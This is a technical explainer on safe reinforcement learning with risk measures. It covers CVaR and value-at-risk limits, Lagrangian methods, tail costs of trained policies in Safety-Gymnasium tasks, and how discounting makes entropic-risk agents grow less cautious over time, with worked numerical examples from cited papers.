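Suppose a policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. A Lagrangian method would lower the weight on cost because the average is below the limit. Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming give this example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, where they measured how large such tails of high-cost episodes are in practice.

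### The average of the worst tenth

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. For the policy above, CVaR is 100 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of ten episodes that cost 100 and ten that cost nothing, so CVaR is 50. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean over all episodes, which is 10.

The lowest cost within the worst fraction of episodes is called value at risk. A limit on it is a chance constraint (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*). It doesn't limit how much the episodes above that value cost. CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction, is never lower than value at risk, so a limit on CVaR also limits value at risk. If the worst tenth of episodes cost at most 25 on average, then at most 10% of episodes cost more than 25, and the size of the excess is limited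 too.

To evaluate a policy, one can sort its episodes by cost and average the worst. Training needs a formula that works with expectations, which Rockafellar and Uryasev supplied in 2000:

> CVaR(C) = minimum over ν of: ν + (1/α) E[ max(0, C − ν) ]

Here C is the cumulative cost and ν is a threshold. For the example policy and α = 0.1, any ν from 0 to 100 gives ν + 10 × 0.1 × (100 − ν) = 100, and any other ν gives more. For α = 0.2 and ν between 0 and 100, the expression is ν + 5 × 0.1 × (100 − ν) = 50 + ν/2, which has its minimum of 50 at ν = 0. In general, the expression is smallest when ν is the value at risk.

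Because CVaR is a minimum, any choice of ν gives an upper bound. If costs can't be negative, ν = 0 gives

> CVaR(C) ≤ E[C] / α

A limit of 25 on the average cost allows an average of up to 250 over the worst tenth of episodes, which a policy reaches if all its cost falls in that tenth. To guarantee a worst-tenth average of at most 25, the limit on the overall average has to be 2.5. Like the union bound, this conversion is often too strict. A policy with a cost of exactly 20 in every episode would fail the 2.5 limit, even though its worst-tenth average is only 20.

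Overspending can also be small but very common. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example in which the agent can either move at each step, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or do nothing. The limit on expected cost is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step satisfies this limit on average but exceeds 1.95 in 81% of episodes. The best policy under the limit moves with probability 0.975 and exceeds 1.95 in 95% of episodes. Each of these episodes goes over by only 0.05.

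### How large are the tails of trained policies?

Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25. They tested each trained policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, each with a new layout, and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes. SAC-Lagrangian in the table combines a Lagrange multiplier with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards some randomness in the choice of actions and reuses old experience.

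| Task | Method | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of the limit | Mean cost | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | Constrained policy optimization | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
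| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

Only constrained policy optimization kept its average cost within the limit. The worst tenth of its episodes accounted for 73% of its total cost, and the other episodes had an average cost below 6. The policies in the other eight rows also exceeded the average limit, so they are weaker evidence against average limits. A later experiment on the task PointPush1 provides a clearer case. One method had a mean cost of 20 across all episodes and 204 across the worst tenth, so that tenth accounted for practically all of its cost.

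Stricter constraints didn't help in these tasks. Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, with four kinds of constraint:

- in 13 runs, the agent pursued reward freely only in states from which a critic predicted that it could stay safe;
- in four runs, the state included the remaining budget, as in Sauté RL;
- in 12 runs, the multiplier followed the tail of recent episode costs instead of their average;
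- in nine runs, the critic predicted the whole distribution of future cost, and the agent paid a penalty for its upper tail.

As the penalties increased, return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1 it stayed between 200 and 420. A robot that stood still would presumably avoid most of this cost, so the trained policies were not useful and could have been safer.

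### Where tail control worked

The results were much better when Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC on four running tasks, where each step above a speed limit costs 1. OQ-SAC explores optimistically and penalizes the predicted tail of the cost. Its average worst-tenth cost was 0 on HalfCheetah, 0.9 on Ant, 1.0 on Hopper and 10.7 on Walker2d. Every training run met the limit of 25 except one of the five on Walker2d, which reached 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian had a worst-tenth cost of 597 on HalfCheetah.

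However, the tail penalty wasn't essential. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized only the mean predicted cost also met the tail limit in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian met it when the limit on average cost during training was 10 for HalfCheetah and 5 for Hopper, though each result comes from a single run. Guaranteeing the tail limit would require an average limit of 2.5, so a looser one was enough in these cases.

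Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all 200 of OQ-SAC's episodes in a further test were safe, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe and earned a high return.

This comes close to restating the result, since a policy whose episodes are nearly all safe usually has a safe tail. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, however, 94% of episodes were safe and the worst-tenth cost was still 116, so the six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177. A more basic difference may be that a running robot can always slow down, while the danger in a navigation task depends on a layout that the robot doesn't choose.

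The evidence isn't enough to identify the cause, because every success was in a running task and every complete failure was in a navigation task. Any other difference between the two groups could explain the pattern. To test this, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. But they trained only one policy per setting, the two-hazard result didn't fit the trend, and none of the policies met the limit. Most of the main results come from three training runs, and each tail estimate uses only ten episodes.

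### Training with a limit on the tail

Chow and colleagues put the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula into the Lagrangian. After each batch of episodes, their algorithm makes three adjustments:

1. It raises the threshold ν if more than a fraction α of the episodes cost at least ν, and lowers it if fewer do.
2. It changes the policy to earn more reward and to avoid episodes that cost more than ν. The penalty for such an episode is λ(C − ν)/α, and cheaper episodes carry no penalty.
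3. It raises λ if the estimated CVaR is above the limit d, and lowers it otherwise.

The threshold changes fastest and λ slowest, so the slower quantities are nearly fixed during each adjustment. For the example policy, the adjustment to λ is now proportional to 100 − 25 = 75, whereas a limit on the average would give 10 − 25 = −15. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best overall. The algorithm also learns slowly about the tail, because at α = 0.1 only about one episode in ten incurs a penalty.

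They discount costs under the CVaR limit because, in finance and marketing, current costs often matter more than later ones. They don't discount costs under chance constraints because, in engineering, a future threat is often as serious as a present one. By that reasoning, costs under a CVaR limit on physical harm should not be discounted either, and they note that their analysis extends to undiscounted costs.

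### Why the agent has to remember its costs

CVaR here is a static risk measure, meaning it applies once, to the total cost of the run, rather than again at every step as a nested CVaR does. With a static measure, the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already incurred.

Suppose the first leg of a robot's delivery costs 0 or 20, with equal probability. On the second leg, the robot can drive slowly at no cost, or fast for a reward of 1 and a cost of 10. The limit is that the worst half of runs must cost at most 20 on average. A robot that remembers the first cost can drive fast whenever it was 0. Its runs then cost 10 or 20, so it meets the limit and earns 0.5 on average. If a robot doesn't remember the first cost and drives fast with probability p, its worst half of runs costs 20 + 10p on average, so it can never drive fast without exceeding the limit.

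Once ν is fixed, the agent is penalized only for total cost above ν, at λ/α per unit. Chow and colleagues therefore add one number to the state, so the agent doesn't have to remember the whole history. The number starts at ν and changes by the same rule as the remaining budget. If it is negative at the end of the run, the agent receives a penalty of λ/α for each unit below zero. An algorithm can then treat the problem for given ν and λ as an ordinary Markov decision process. The only difference from tracking the budget itself is that the number starts at ν, which the algorithm has to find, instead of at d, the starting value for a limit on every run.

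### A shortcut that underestimates the risk

Accumulated cost can take a great many values, which makes exact computation slow. Many researchers therefore tracked a tail fraction between 0 and 1 instead, using a correct formula for splitting CVaR by state:

> CVaR of the total = maximum over w of: Σ w(s) × (CVaR of the cost from state s, at tail fraction α w(s)/p(s))

Here p(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and w(s) is the share of the worst episodes that start there. The shares add up to 1, and no w(s) can exceed p(s)/α. In 2015, Chow and different co-authors proposed turning this into a dynamic programme by choosing the best action separately for each state and tail fraction.

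Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this can give the wrong answer, however finely one divides the range of tail fractions. Their counterexample uses rewards, but subtracting each reward from 100 turns it into costs. Half of all runs start in state 2 and cost 90. The other half start in state 1, where the agent has two options:

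- a safe action that costs 100;
- a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise.

The aim is to minimize the average cost of the worst half of runs. With the safe action, this average is 100. With the gamble, 20% of all runs cost 150, and the rest of the worst half are runs from state 2, which cost 90, so the average is (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114. Choosing between the two actions at random doesn't bring the average below 100, so 100 is the lowest possible average.

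The dynamic programme gives 96. If w is the share of the worst half that starts in state 1, the formula inside the maximum is 90 + 10w for the safe action. For the gamble, it is 90 + 60w up to w = 0.4 and 150 − 90w after that. The programme takes the lower value for each w, which comes from the safe action up to w = 0.6 and the gamble beyond it. The highest of these lower values is 96, at w = 0.6. But a real agent must choose its action without knowing w, and no policy achieves 96.

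This error is dangerous because, with a limit of 98, someone using the programme would wrongly conclude that a suitable policy exists. Hau and colleagues list several later methods that relied on the 2015 result, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. The splitting formula is still valid for measuring the CVaR of a fixed policy, and a similar method works for optimizing value at risk. Methods that keep the accumulated reward or cost in the state don't have this problem.

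### Critics that predict a whole distribution

WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), the method of Yang and colleagues, estimates the tail without needing complete episodes. Its cost critic predicts the mean and variance of the discounted future cost after each action. If this cost follows a normal distribution, its CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.75 for α = 0.1. The agent's objective uses this estimate instead of the expected cost.

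Accident costs are often far from normally distributed. The example policy has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the normal approximation gives an estimate of 63 when the true value is 100. If only 2% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, the estimate is 27 and the true value is 20. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* that the normal approximation may underestimate cost. They offer a second critic that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution directly and leads to more cautious behavior.

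Even a perfect critic of this kind predicts only the cost still to come, which differs from the CVaR of a whole episode. If an episode has already incurred a cost of 24 and its remaining tail cost is 20, it is within a limit of 25 at that moment because the prediction leaves out the 24.

Discounting can also change which episodes count as the worst, since unsafe steps late in a long episode have almost no weight. At γ = 0.99, a 1,000-step episode with 100 unsafe steps at the end has a much lower discounted cost than one with 25 at the start.

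The third difference is that the critic predicts a separate tail for each state. Suppose the ten bad episodes of the example policy all start in crowded layouts, where a cost of 100 is certain, and the other 90 start in empty ones. The correct CVaR at the start is 100 in a crowded layout and 0 in an empty one. These values average 10 over all episodes, which is the same as the mean cost. Yang and colleagues define a safe policy as one that meets the limit at every step, but their rule for updating λ uses an average over sampled states.

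Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, found that WCSAC with a quantile critic earned the most reward in their Safety Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the limits. They attribute this to the average of the per-state risks being lower than the risk of the whole run. Tetteh and Fleming tested the version of WCSAC with a normal distribution on the running tasks, using a fixed λ. It met the tail limit in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, though its return on Ant was −683. Its worst-tenth costs were 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper.

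The critic can also underestimate the tail of the cost distribution early in training, which keeps λ too low to correct the policy. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) addresses this by updating λ from the CVaR of the costs of actual episodes. This removes one source of error, but several of Tetteh and Fleming's failed navigation runs used a similar rule.

### When no multiplier gives the right policy

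With a limit on expected cost, the search for λ normally leads to the best reward within the limit. This property, called strong duality, relies on expected cost averaging across policies. If an agent uses one policy in a quarter of its episodes and another in the rest, its expected cost is a quarter of the first policy's expected cost plus three quarters of the second's. Its CVaR generally isn't the same weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs.

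Suppose a robot makes one decision per episode. A shortcut earns 100 and costs 100, and the normal route earns and costs nothing. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability q, its worst-tenth cost is 1,000q up to q = 0.1 and 100 after that. With a limit of 25, the best q is 0.025, for an average reward of 2.5. The Lagrangian is

> 100q − λ (worst-tenth cost − 25)

For any λ, the Lagrangian is highest at either q = 0, where it is 25λ, or q = 1, where it is 100 − 75λ. This maximum is lowest at λ = 1, where it is 25. That is ten times the reward that the robot can earn within the limit, and no λ makes q = 0.025 the best choice.

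Averaging the worst-tenth cost across training rounds can then be misleading. If the robot always takes the shortcut in a quarter of the rounds and never does in the others, the average is 25. But a quarter of all its episodes cost 100, so the worst tenth of all episodes cost 100. Averaging the expected cost across rounds would have given the correct expected cost for all episodes.

*Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP* (Ghosh and Moharrami, 2025) describes the same problem for limits on entropic risk. Entropic risk isn't a weighted sum of visit frequencies, so the usual argument for strong duality doesn't apply. The paper's algorithm adds a budget variable to the state and caps λ. The bound on its total violation grows as the 3/4 power of the number of episodes, so halving the bound on the average violation takes 16 times as many episodes.

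Fixing the threshold ν before searching for λ avoids the problem. In the shortcut example with ν = 0, the CVaR limit becomes 10 × 100q ≤ 25. This is an ordinary limit on expected cost, and it gives the correct answer, q = 0.025. The algorithm then has to repeat the search for other values of ν and keep the best result.

Kim and colleagues use this two-level approach for a broader class of limits called spectral risk measures. These are weighted averages of all outcomes, in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the worst fraction α and none to the rest, so at α = 0.1 it is 100 for both a 10% chance of a cost of 100 and a 5% chance of a cost of 200. A power-weighted measure, one of the alternatives Kim and colleagues tested, is 65 for the more frequent accident and 80 for the more severe one.

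A general spectral measure needs several thresholds instead of one. The inner level of the algorithm learns the best policy for each set of thresholds. The outer level keeps a probability distribution over the sets and shifts it towards those whose policies earn the most reward within the limits. Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best policy if the numbers of states, actions and threshold sets are finite, while earlier methods guaranteed only a local optimum.

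Kim and colleagues compared the method with five others on legged robots and Safety Gymnasium tasks, with limits on the worst quarter of outcomes. It earned the most reward among the methods that met the limits in every task. But those comparisons used average cost rates, which don't show whether the worst quarter met the limit. To keep the comparison fair, they also left the accumulated cost out of the networks' inputs, although their proof requires it.

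## Why does discounting make some risk-averse agents care less about risk later?

CVaR depends only on the worst fraction of runs. The entropic risk measure (ERM) depends on every run but gives high costs exponentially more weight, which makes it much easier to optimize over many steps. But an agent that minimizes the ERM of its discounted cost plans to be careful at the start of a run and to consider almost only expected cost later.

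### The entropic risk measure

For a random cost X and a risk aversion β greater than zero, the definition is

> ERM(X; β) = (1/β) × ln E[ exp(βX) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm turns the result back into units of cost, so a certain cost of 5 has an ERM of 5. The policy from the CVaR example, with a cost of 100 in one run out of ten and no cost otherwise, has these values:

| Risk aversion β | ERM |
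|---|---|
| close to 0 | 10 (the mean) |
| 0.001 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 15.9 |
| 0.1 | 77.0 |
| 1 | 97.7 |

As β grows, ERM approaches the worst possible cost, 100. For small β, it is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The variance here is 900, so β = 0.001 adds about 0.45 to the mean of 10. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) traces this objective to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. It describes ERM as the most widely used measure in risk-sensitive sequential decisions, mainly because its mathematics is manageable.

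The effect of β depends on the units of cost. A designer who switches from dollars to cents makes every cost 100 times as large and has to divide β by 100 to get the same decisions. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément, 2024) lists this dependence on units among the drawbacks of ERM, along with the difficulty of interpreting β. Discounting also makes later costs smaller, but β stays the same.

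### How discounting lowers risk aversion

A cost X at step t enters the discounted total as γᵗX. Multiplying and dividing by γᵗ gives

> ERM(γᵗX; β) = (1/β) × ln E[ exp(βγᵗX) ]
>
> = γᵗ × (1/(βγᵗ)) × ln E[ exp(βγᵗX) ]
>
> = γᵗ × ERM(X; βγᵗ)

*RASR* (2022), a paper on planning with an uncertain model, calls this property positive quasi-homogeneity. The factor γᵗ in front is ordinary discounting, which applies equally to certain and uncertain costs. But the risk aversion also falls, from β to βγᵗ. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the effective risk aversion is 0.37 at step 100 and 0.007 at step 500.

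Suppose an agent can avoid a 10% chance of a cost of 10 by accepting a guaranteed cost at the same step. A risk-neutral agent, which considers only expected cost, accepts a guaranteed cost of up to 1 at any step, because discounting shrinks both options by the same factor. The table shows how large a guaranteed cost an agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.99 accepts, according to its plan at the start of the run.

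| Step | Effective risk aversion | Highest certain cost the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.70 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 4.28 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 1.85 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 1.03 |

Discounting multiplies the mean of a later cost by γᵗ but its variance by γ²ᵗ, so under the variance approximation the penalty for risk shrinks twice as fast as the mean.

At γ = 0.99, making an accident ten times worse keeps the agent cautious for only about 229 more steps. ERM is close to the mean when βγᵗ times the size of the cost is well below 1. With β = 1, this product falls to 1 at about step 229 for a cost of 10, step 458 for a cost of 100 and step 687 for a cost of 1,000.

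Discounted budgets make late harm count less than early harm. Discounting also causes a separate problem for some risk-averse agents by changing their choice between two options at the same late step.

Control theorists came across this effect decades ago. Hansen and Sargent (2014) recount in *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control* that Jacobson's 1973 version of risk-adjusted control had no discounting, and that later researchers extended the method to discounted problems. In the discounted version, the risk adjustment fades over time.

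### A fading plan or a change of mind

An agent can compute the best plan by working backwards from the last step. In *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the recursion for costs is

> Vₜ(s) = minimum over actions a of: ERM( c(s, a) + γVₜ₊₁(s′); βγᵗ )

Here s′ is the random next state, and Vₜ(s) is the lowest entropic risk the agent can achieve from state s at step t, in the units of that step. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) developed this approach, in which risk aversion depends on the step.

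The agent has to know the current time step, but unlike an agent with a CVaR limit, it doesn't have to remember its past costs. The exponential of total cost is the exponential of past cost times the exponential of future cost, so past costs multiply every option's score by the same number and don't change the ranking. *RASR* notes that even in a run that never ends, there may be no optimal policy that ignores the time step.

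Suppose a robot has the same choice at every step: a detour with a guaranteed cost of 2, or a shortcut with a 10% chance of an accident that has a cost of 10. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, its best plan is to take the detour from step 0 to step 188 and the shortcut at every step after that. It has no accidents in the first 189 steps, then an average of one every ten steps indefinitely.

A robot that carries out this plan never changes its mind. Its caution fades, but exactly as planned.

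Another robot might replan at every step, resetting β to 1 and time to zero. At step 189, the shortcut is an immediate risk, equivalent to a certain cost of 7.70, so the robot takes the detour. It now plans to start taking the shortcut 189 steps later, but it will abandon that plan too when it replans, so it always takes the detour.

The implementation determines which of the two behaviors a designer gets. A policy behaves like the first robot if it is trained on the total from the start of the run and takes the current step as an input, while a planner that starts a new search at each step and resets t to zero behaves like the second.

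Changing plans makes the second robot safer here, but it can also be wasteful. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, gives an example with two payment methods:

- X has a 30% chance of a $1,000 payment in one year;
- Y has a 10% chance of a $2,000 payment in two years.

The yearly discount factor is 0.92 and β is 0.001. Today, the payments have discounted values of $920 and $1,692.80, so the scores are

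> X: 1,000 × ln(0.7 + 0.3 × exp(0.92)) = 373.5
>
> Y: 1,000 × ln(0.9 + 0.1 × exp(1.6928)) = 367.0

Lower is better, so the decision maker chooses Y. Just before the end of the first year, X is due immediately and Y is a year away:

> X: 1,000 × ln(0.7 + 0.3 × exp(1)) = 415.7
>
> Y: 1,000 × ln(0.9 + 0.1 × exp(1.84)) = 425.0

Now X is better, even though Osogami assumes that the decision maker learns nothing about either payment during the year. A risk-neutral person would choose Y both times, because its expected cost is 169 against 276 for X today, and 184 against 300 a year later.

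The identity explains the reversal. Today, the decision maker evaluates a choice one year ahead with an effective risk aversion of 0.92 × 0.001 = 0.00092. A year later, they use the full 0.001. The preference switches at about 0.000955, between these two values. Y has the larger possible payment, so it becomes less attractive as risk aversion rises. Someone with these preferences would pay about $6 today to have Y instead of X, and about $9 a year later to switch back.

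A committed decision maker would keep using 0.00092 for that choice and stick with Y. This explains why two papers appear to disagree, though each is right about the kind of agent it considers. Osogami concludes that ERM is not time-consistent when costs are discounted. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes agents with objectives of this kind as time-consistent, because they keep judging their actions by the preferences they had at the start.

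### When does the policy settle down?

In *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove that, for every discount factor below 1 and every level of risk aversion, a committed agent has an optimal policy that follows the same rule at every step after some finite time. They call this property ultimate stationarity.

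The proof starts with values of the risk aversion β close to zero. The difference between the scores of two fixed policies is a smooth (analytic) function of β, so unless it is always zero, it can't change sign infinitely often near zero. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many fixed policies, so one of them must be optimal for every β in some interval next to zero. Since βγᵗ shrinks towards zero, it enters this interval after a finite number of steps and stays there.

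The agent settles on a policy that minimizes expected discounted cost. Its risk aversion only affects the choice among policies that tie on expected discounted cost. Among those, it picks the one with the lowest variance and uses higher moments of the cost to break any further ties.

An older paper stated the theorem, but Bäuerle and colleagues could not reproduce parts of its proof and found an error in one lemma. The result requires finitely many states and actions. With infinitely many states, the agent may never settle on one rule.

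They illustrate the theorem with a series of lotteries, one every two steps, each with a prize of 7. Before each lottery, the agent has three options: pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have a 20% chance. With a risk aversion of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the best plan is to take the certain payment in the first four lotteries and pay for the 80% chance in all later ones. This plan scores 22.8 under a version of ERM for rewards, where higher is better. Always paying for the 80% chance scores 21.4, and always taking the certain payment scores 15.6.

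The switch comes early. By the fifth lottery, the effective risk aversion is still 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. How long the agent stays cautious therefore depends on the options as well as on γ, so no general rule based on the effective horizon can predict it.

Raising the discount factor delays the switch but does not prevent it. In the same lotteries, the agent takes the certain payment 20 times at γ = 0.99 and about 195 times at γ = 0.999. The robot's switch to the shortcut moves from step 189 to step 1,890. An objective based on the long-run average applies full risk aversion at every step, so it can favour a different policy from the one a discounted agent eventually settles on, however close γ is to 1.

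### How much does an early switch to risk neutrality cost?

Fading caution isn't limited to ERM or to weights of the form γᵗ. In Lemma 6.1, Moghimi and colleagues prove that the agent's ranking of actions approaches that of a risk-neutral agent under these conditions:

- the agent maximizes the expected value of a smooth, strictly increasing utility function of its total discounted reward, and the function's second derivative is bounded;
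- the rewards are bounded;
- the discount weights have a finite sum.

Late in the run, all the remaining discounted rewards together can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth utility curve is nearly straight, so almost only the average outcome matters to the agent. The third condition excludes the common hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt) because their sum is infinite.

For ERM, Theorem 6.2 limits the loss if the agent follows its risk-averse plan up to step T′ and then switches to a risk-neutral policy:

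> loss ≤ βΔ²D²/8

Here Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward at a step, and D is the total weight of all steps from T′ on, which is γ^T′/(1−γ) with ordinary discounting. The formula also works for costs. It follows from Hoeffding's lemma, which implies that the ERM of a quantity with range w exceeds its mean by at most βw²/8. The total weighted cost after the switch has a range of at most ΔD. The risk-neutral policy has the lowest possible mean cost, so its ERM exceeds the best possible ERM by at most β(ΔD)²/8.

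With β = 1, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, a switch at step 500 gives D = 0.657 and a loss of at most 0.054. For a switch at step 100, the bound is about 167, which is useless because the steps from 100 on have a total weight of only 36.6. The bound is smaller than the remaining weight only for switches at step 252 or later.

The loss is only 0.054 because it is calculated from the start, when later accidents count for little. If the agent reconsiders at step 500 with β = 1 and undiscounted present costs, D is 100 again and the same formula gives 1,250. The theorem justifies a simpler calculation for a designer who cares less about late risks, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe after the switch.

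### CVaR can stop caring altogether

Multiplying a cost by γᵗ also multiplies its CVaR by γᵗ, so discounting doesn't make a single later risk look less risky relative to its mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that every risk measure in a family that includes CVaR becomes risk-neutral as the stakes shrink to zero. This is true for ERM but not for CVaR, because CVaR's utility function has a kink.

When an agent minimizes the CVaR of its discounted cost, the penalty has a kink at a threshold ν, because only total cost above ν is penalized. Suppose γ = 0.99, no step costs more than 1, and the total so far is 1 below ν (in the units of the first step). From step 459 on, the remaining costs are discounted so heavily that they cannot push the total above ν, so every action gets the same score, including the most dangerous one. If the total has already passed ν, every further unit of discounted cost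 adds the same penalty, so the agent just minimizes expected cost.

Moghimi and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for rewards. If rewards are positive, the agent may accumulate enough to absorb any possible later loss, and an agent that cares only about CVaR then becomes indifferent between actions. They recommend adding a small weight on the mean so that the agent still prefers some actions. That restores a learning signal, but an agent with a comfortable margin then becomes exactly risk-neutral. Their bound on the loss from an early switch doesn't apply to this mixed objective.

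### Removing the discount factor

Without discounting, every step has weight 1, so the effective risk aversion stays at β. In an episode of fixed length, the robot with β = 1 takes the detour at every step, including the last.

Su and colleagues extend this to runs without a fixed length. Their total-reward criterion adds up undiscounted rewards until the process reaches a final state. They prove that under ERM, some policy without randomness or dependence on time is optimal. For costs, the recursion becomes

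> V(s) = minimum over actions a of: ERM( c(s, a) + V(s′); β )

Unlike earlier results of this kind, this one doesn't require all rewards to have the same sign. It does require the process to be transient, which means that under every fixed deterministic policy, the expected number of visits to each non-final state is finite. A robot that can park forever without reaching a final state violates this condition, even if parking has zero cost.

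Giving every run a small chance of ending after each step has the same effect on expected costs as discounting, but Su and colleagues show that the equivalence fails under risk aversion. Suppose every step costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is exactly 10, so its ERM is 10 for any β. If the run instead continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the undiscounted total still averages 10 but is now random. Its ERM is 13.4 at β = 0.05 and 30.3 at β = 0.1, and it is infinite from about β = 0.105. Above this point, the exponential of β times a run's cost grows faster with the run's length than the probability of such a run shrinks.

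This can severely limit how cautious the agent can be. If the robot's run has a 1% chance of ending after each step, always taking the detour has an infinite ERM unless β is below about 0.005. At that level, the robot treats a 10% chance of a cost of 10 like a certain cost of 1.02, so it takes the shortcut every time. Its caution no longer fades, but it is very slight throughout. A fixed horizon avoids the problem, but the policy may then depend on the time left.

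Su and colleagues prefer a related measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR), which chooses β automatically. For costs, it is

> EVaR(X) = minimum over β of: ERM(X; β) + ln(1/α)/β

EVaR's parameter is a tail fraction α, as for CVaR, and it doesn't depend on the units of cost. Because EVaR is a minimum over β, it stays finite even if some β gives an infinite ERM, as long as a smaller β gives a finite one. EVaR can differ a lot from CVaR, although Su and colleagues describe it as a close approximation. For the policy with a 10% chance of a cost of 100, EVaR at α = 0.2 is about 86, while CVaR is 50.

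EVaR doesn't prevent fading if costs are discounted. It selects one β for the whole run, and from then on the best plan is an ERM plan whose caution fades as before. Su and colleagues compare what an optimal policy may need to know under each measure:

| Risk measure | With discounting | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Current state | Current state |
| ERM | Current state and time | Current state |
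| EVaR | Current state and time | Current state |
| Static CVaR | History of the run | History of the run |

These methods need a model of the environment. Su, Hau and colleagues remove that need in *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning* by adapting Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. They change the loss function so that the estimates approach an entropic risk instead of an average. They prove that the method converges under conditions that include bounded estimation errors, and test it on a small grid where the agent has to walk past a cliff.

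## Should risk be measured at each step, on the total, or recursively?

An agent with a static CVaR limit has to remember its past costs, and an agent that minimises the ERM of a discounted total plans to be less cautious later. In both cases, the designer measures the risk of the whole total at once. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz mention two alternatives: measure the risk of each step and add up the results, or apply the risk measure again at every step, working back from the end. If ρ stands for a risk measure such as CVaR, the three methods are:

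| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sum of step risks | ρ(c₀) + γρ(c₁) + γ²ρ(c₂) + … |
| Risk of the total (static) | ρ( c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ) |
| Nested risk | ρ( c₀ + γρ( c₁ + γρ( c₂ + … ) ) ) |

Each inner ρ in the nested formula uses what the agent will know at that step. If ρ is the expectation, all three formulas give the same number.

### Adding up the risk of each step

A sum of step risks takes no account of whether the bad steps come together. Osogami shows this with two ways of paying:

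- A costs $1,000 today, for certain;
- B has a 4.75% chance of costing $1,000 on every one of 20 days, and otherwise costs nothing.

Payment method B costs $950 on average, slightly less than A, but it can cost $20,000, so a cautious person could reasonably choose A. A disutility function u measures how bad a cost is, with u(0) = 0 and higher values for higher costs. Someone who adds up disutilities day by day scores each payment method by its discounted sum of expected disutilities, Σ γᵗ E[u(cₜ)]. Osogami proves that this person will never choose A.

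The score of A is u(1,000). Each day of B has an expected disutility of 0.0475 × u(1,000), so

> score of B = 0.0475 × u(1,000) × (1 + γ + … + γ¹⁹) ≤ 20 × 0.0475 × u(1,000) = 0.95 × u(1,000)

This is lower than A's score for every u and every γ. Making u steeper doesn't change this, because no single day costs more than $1,000.

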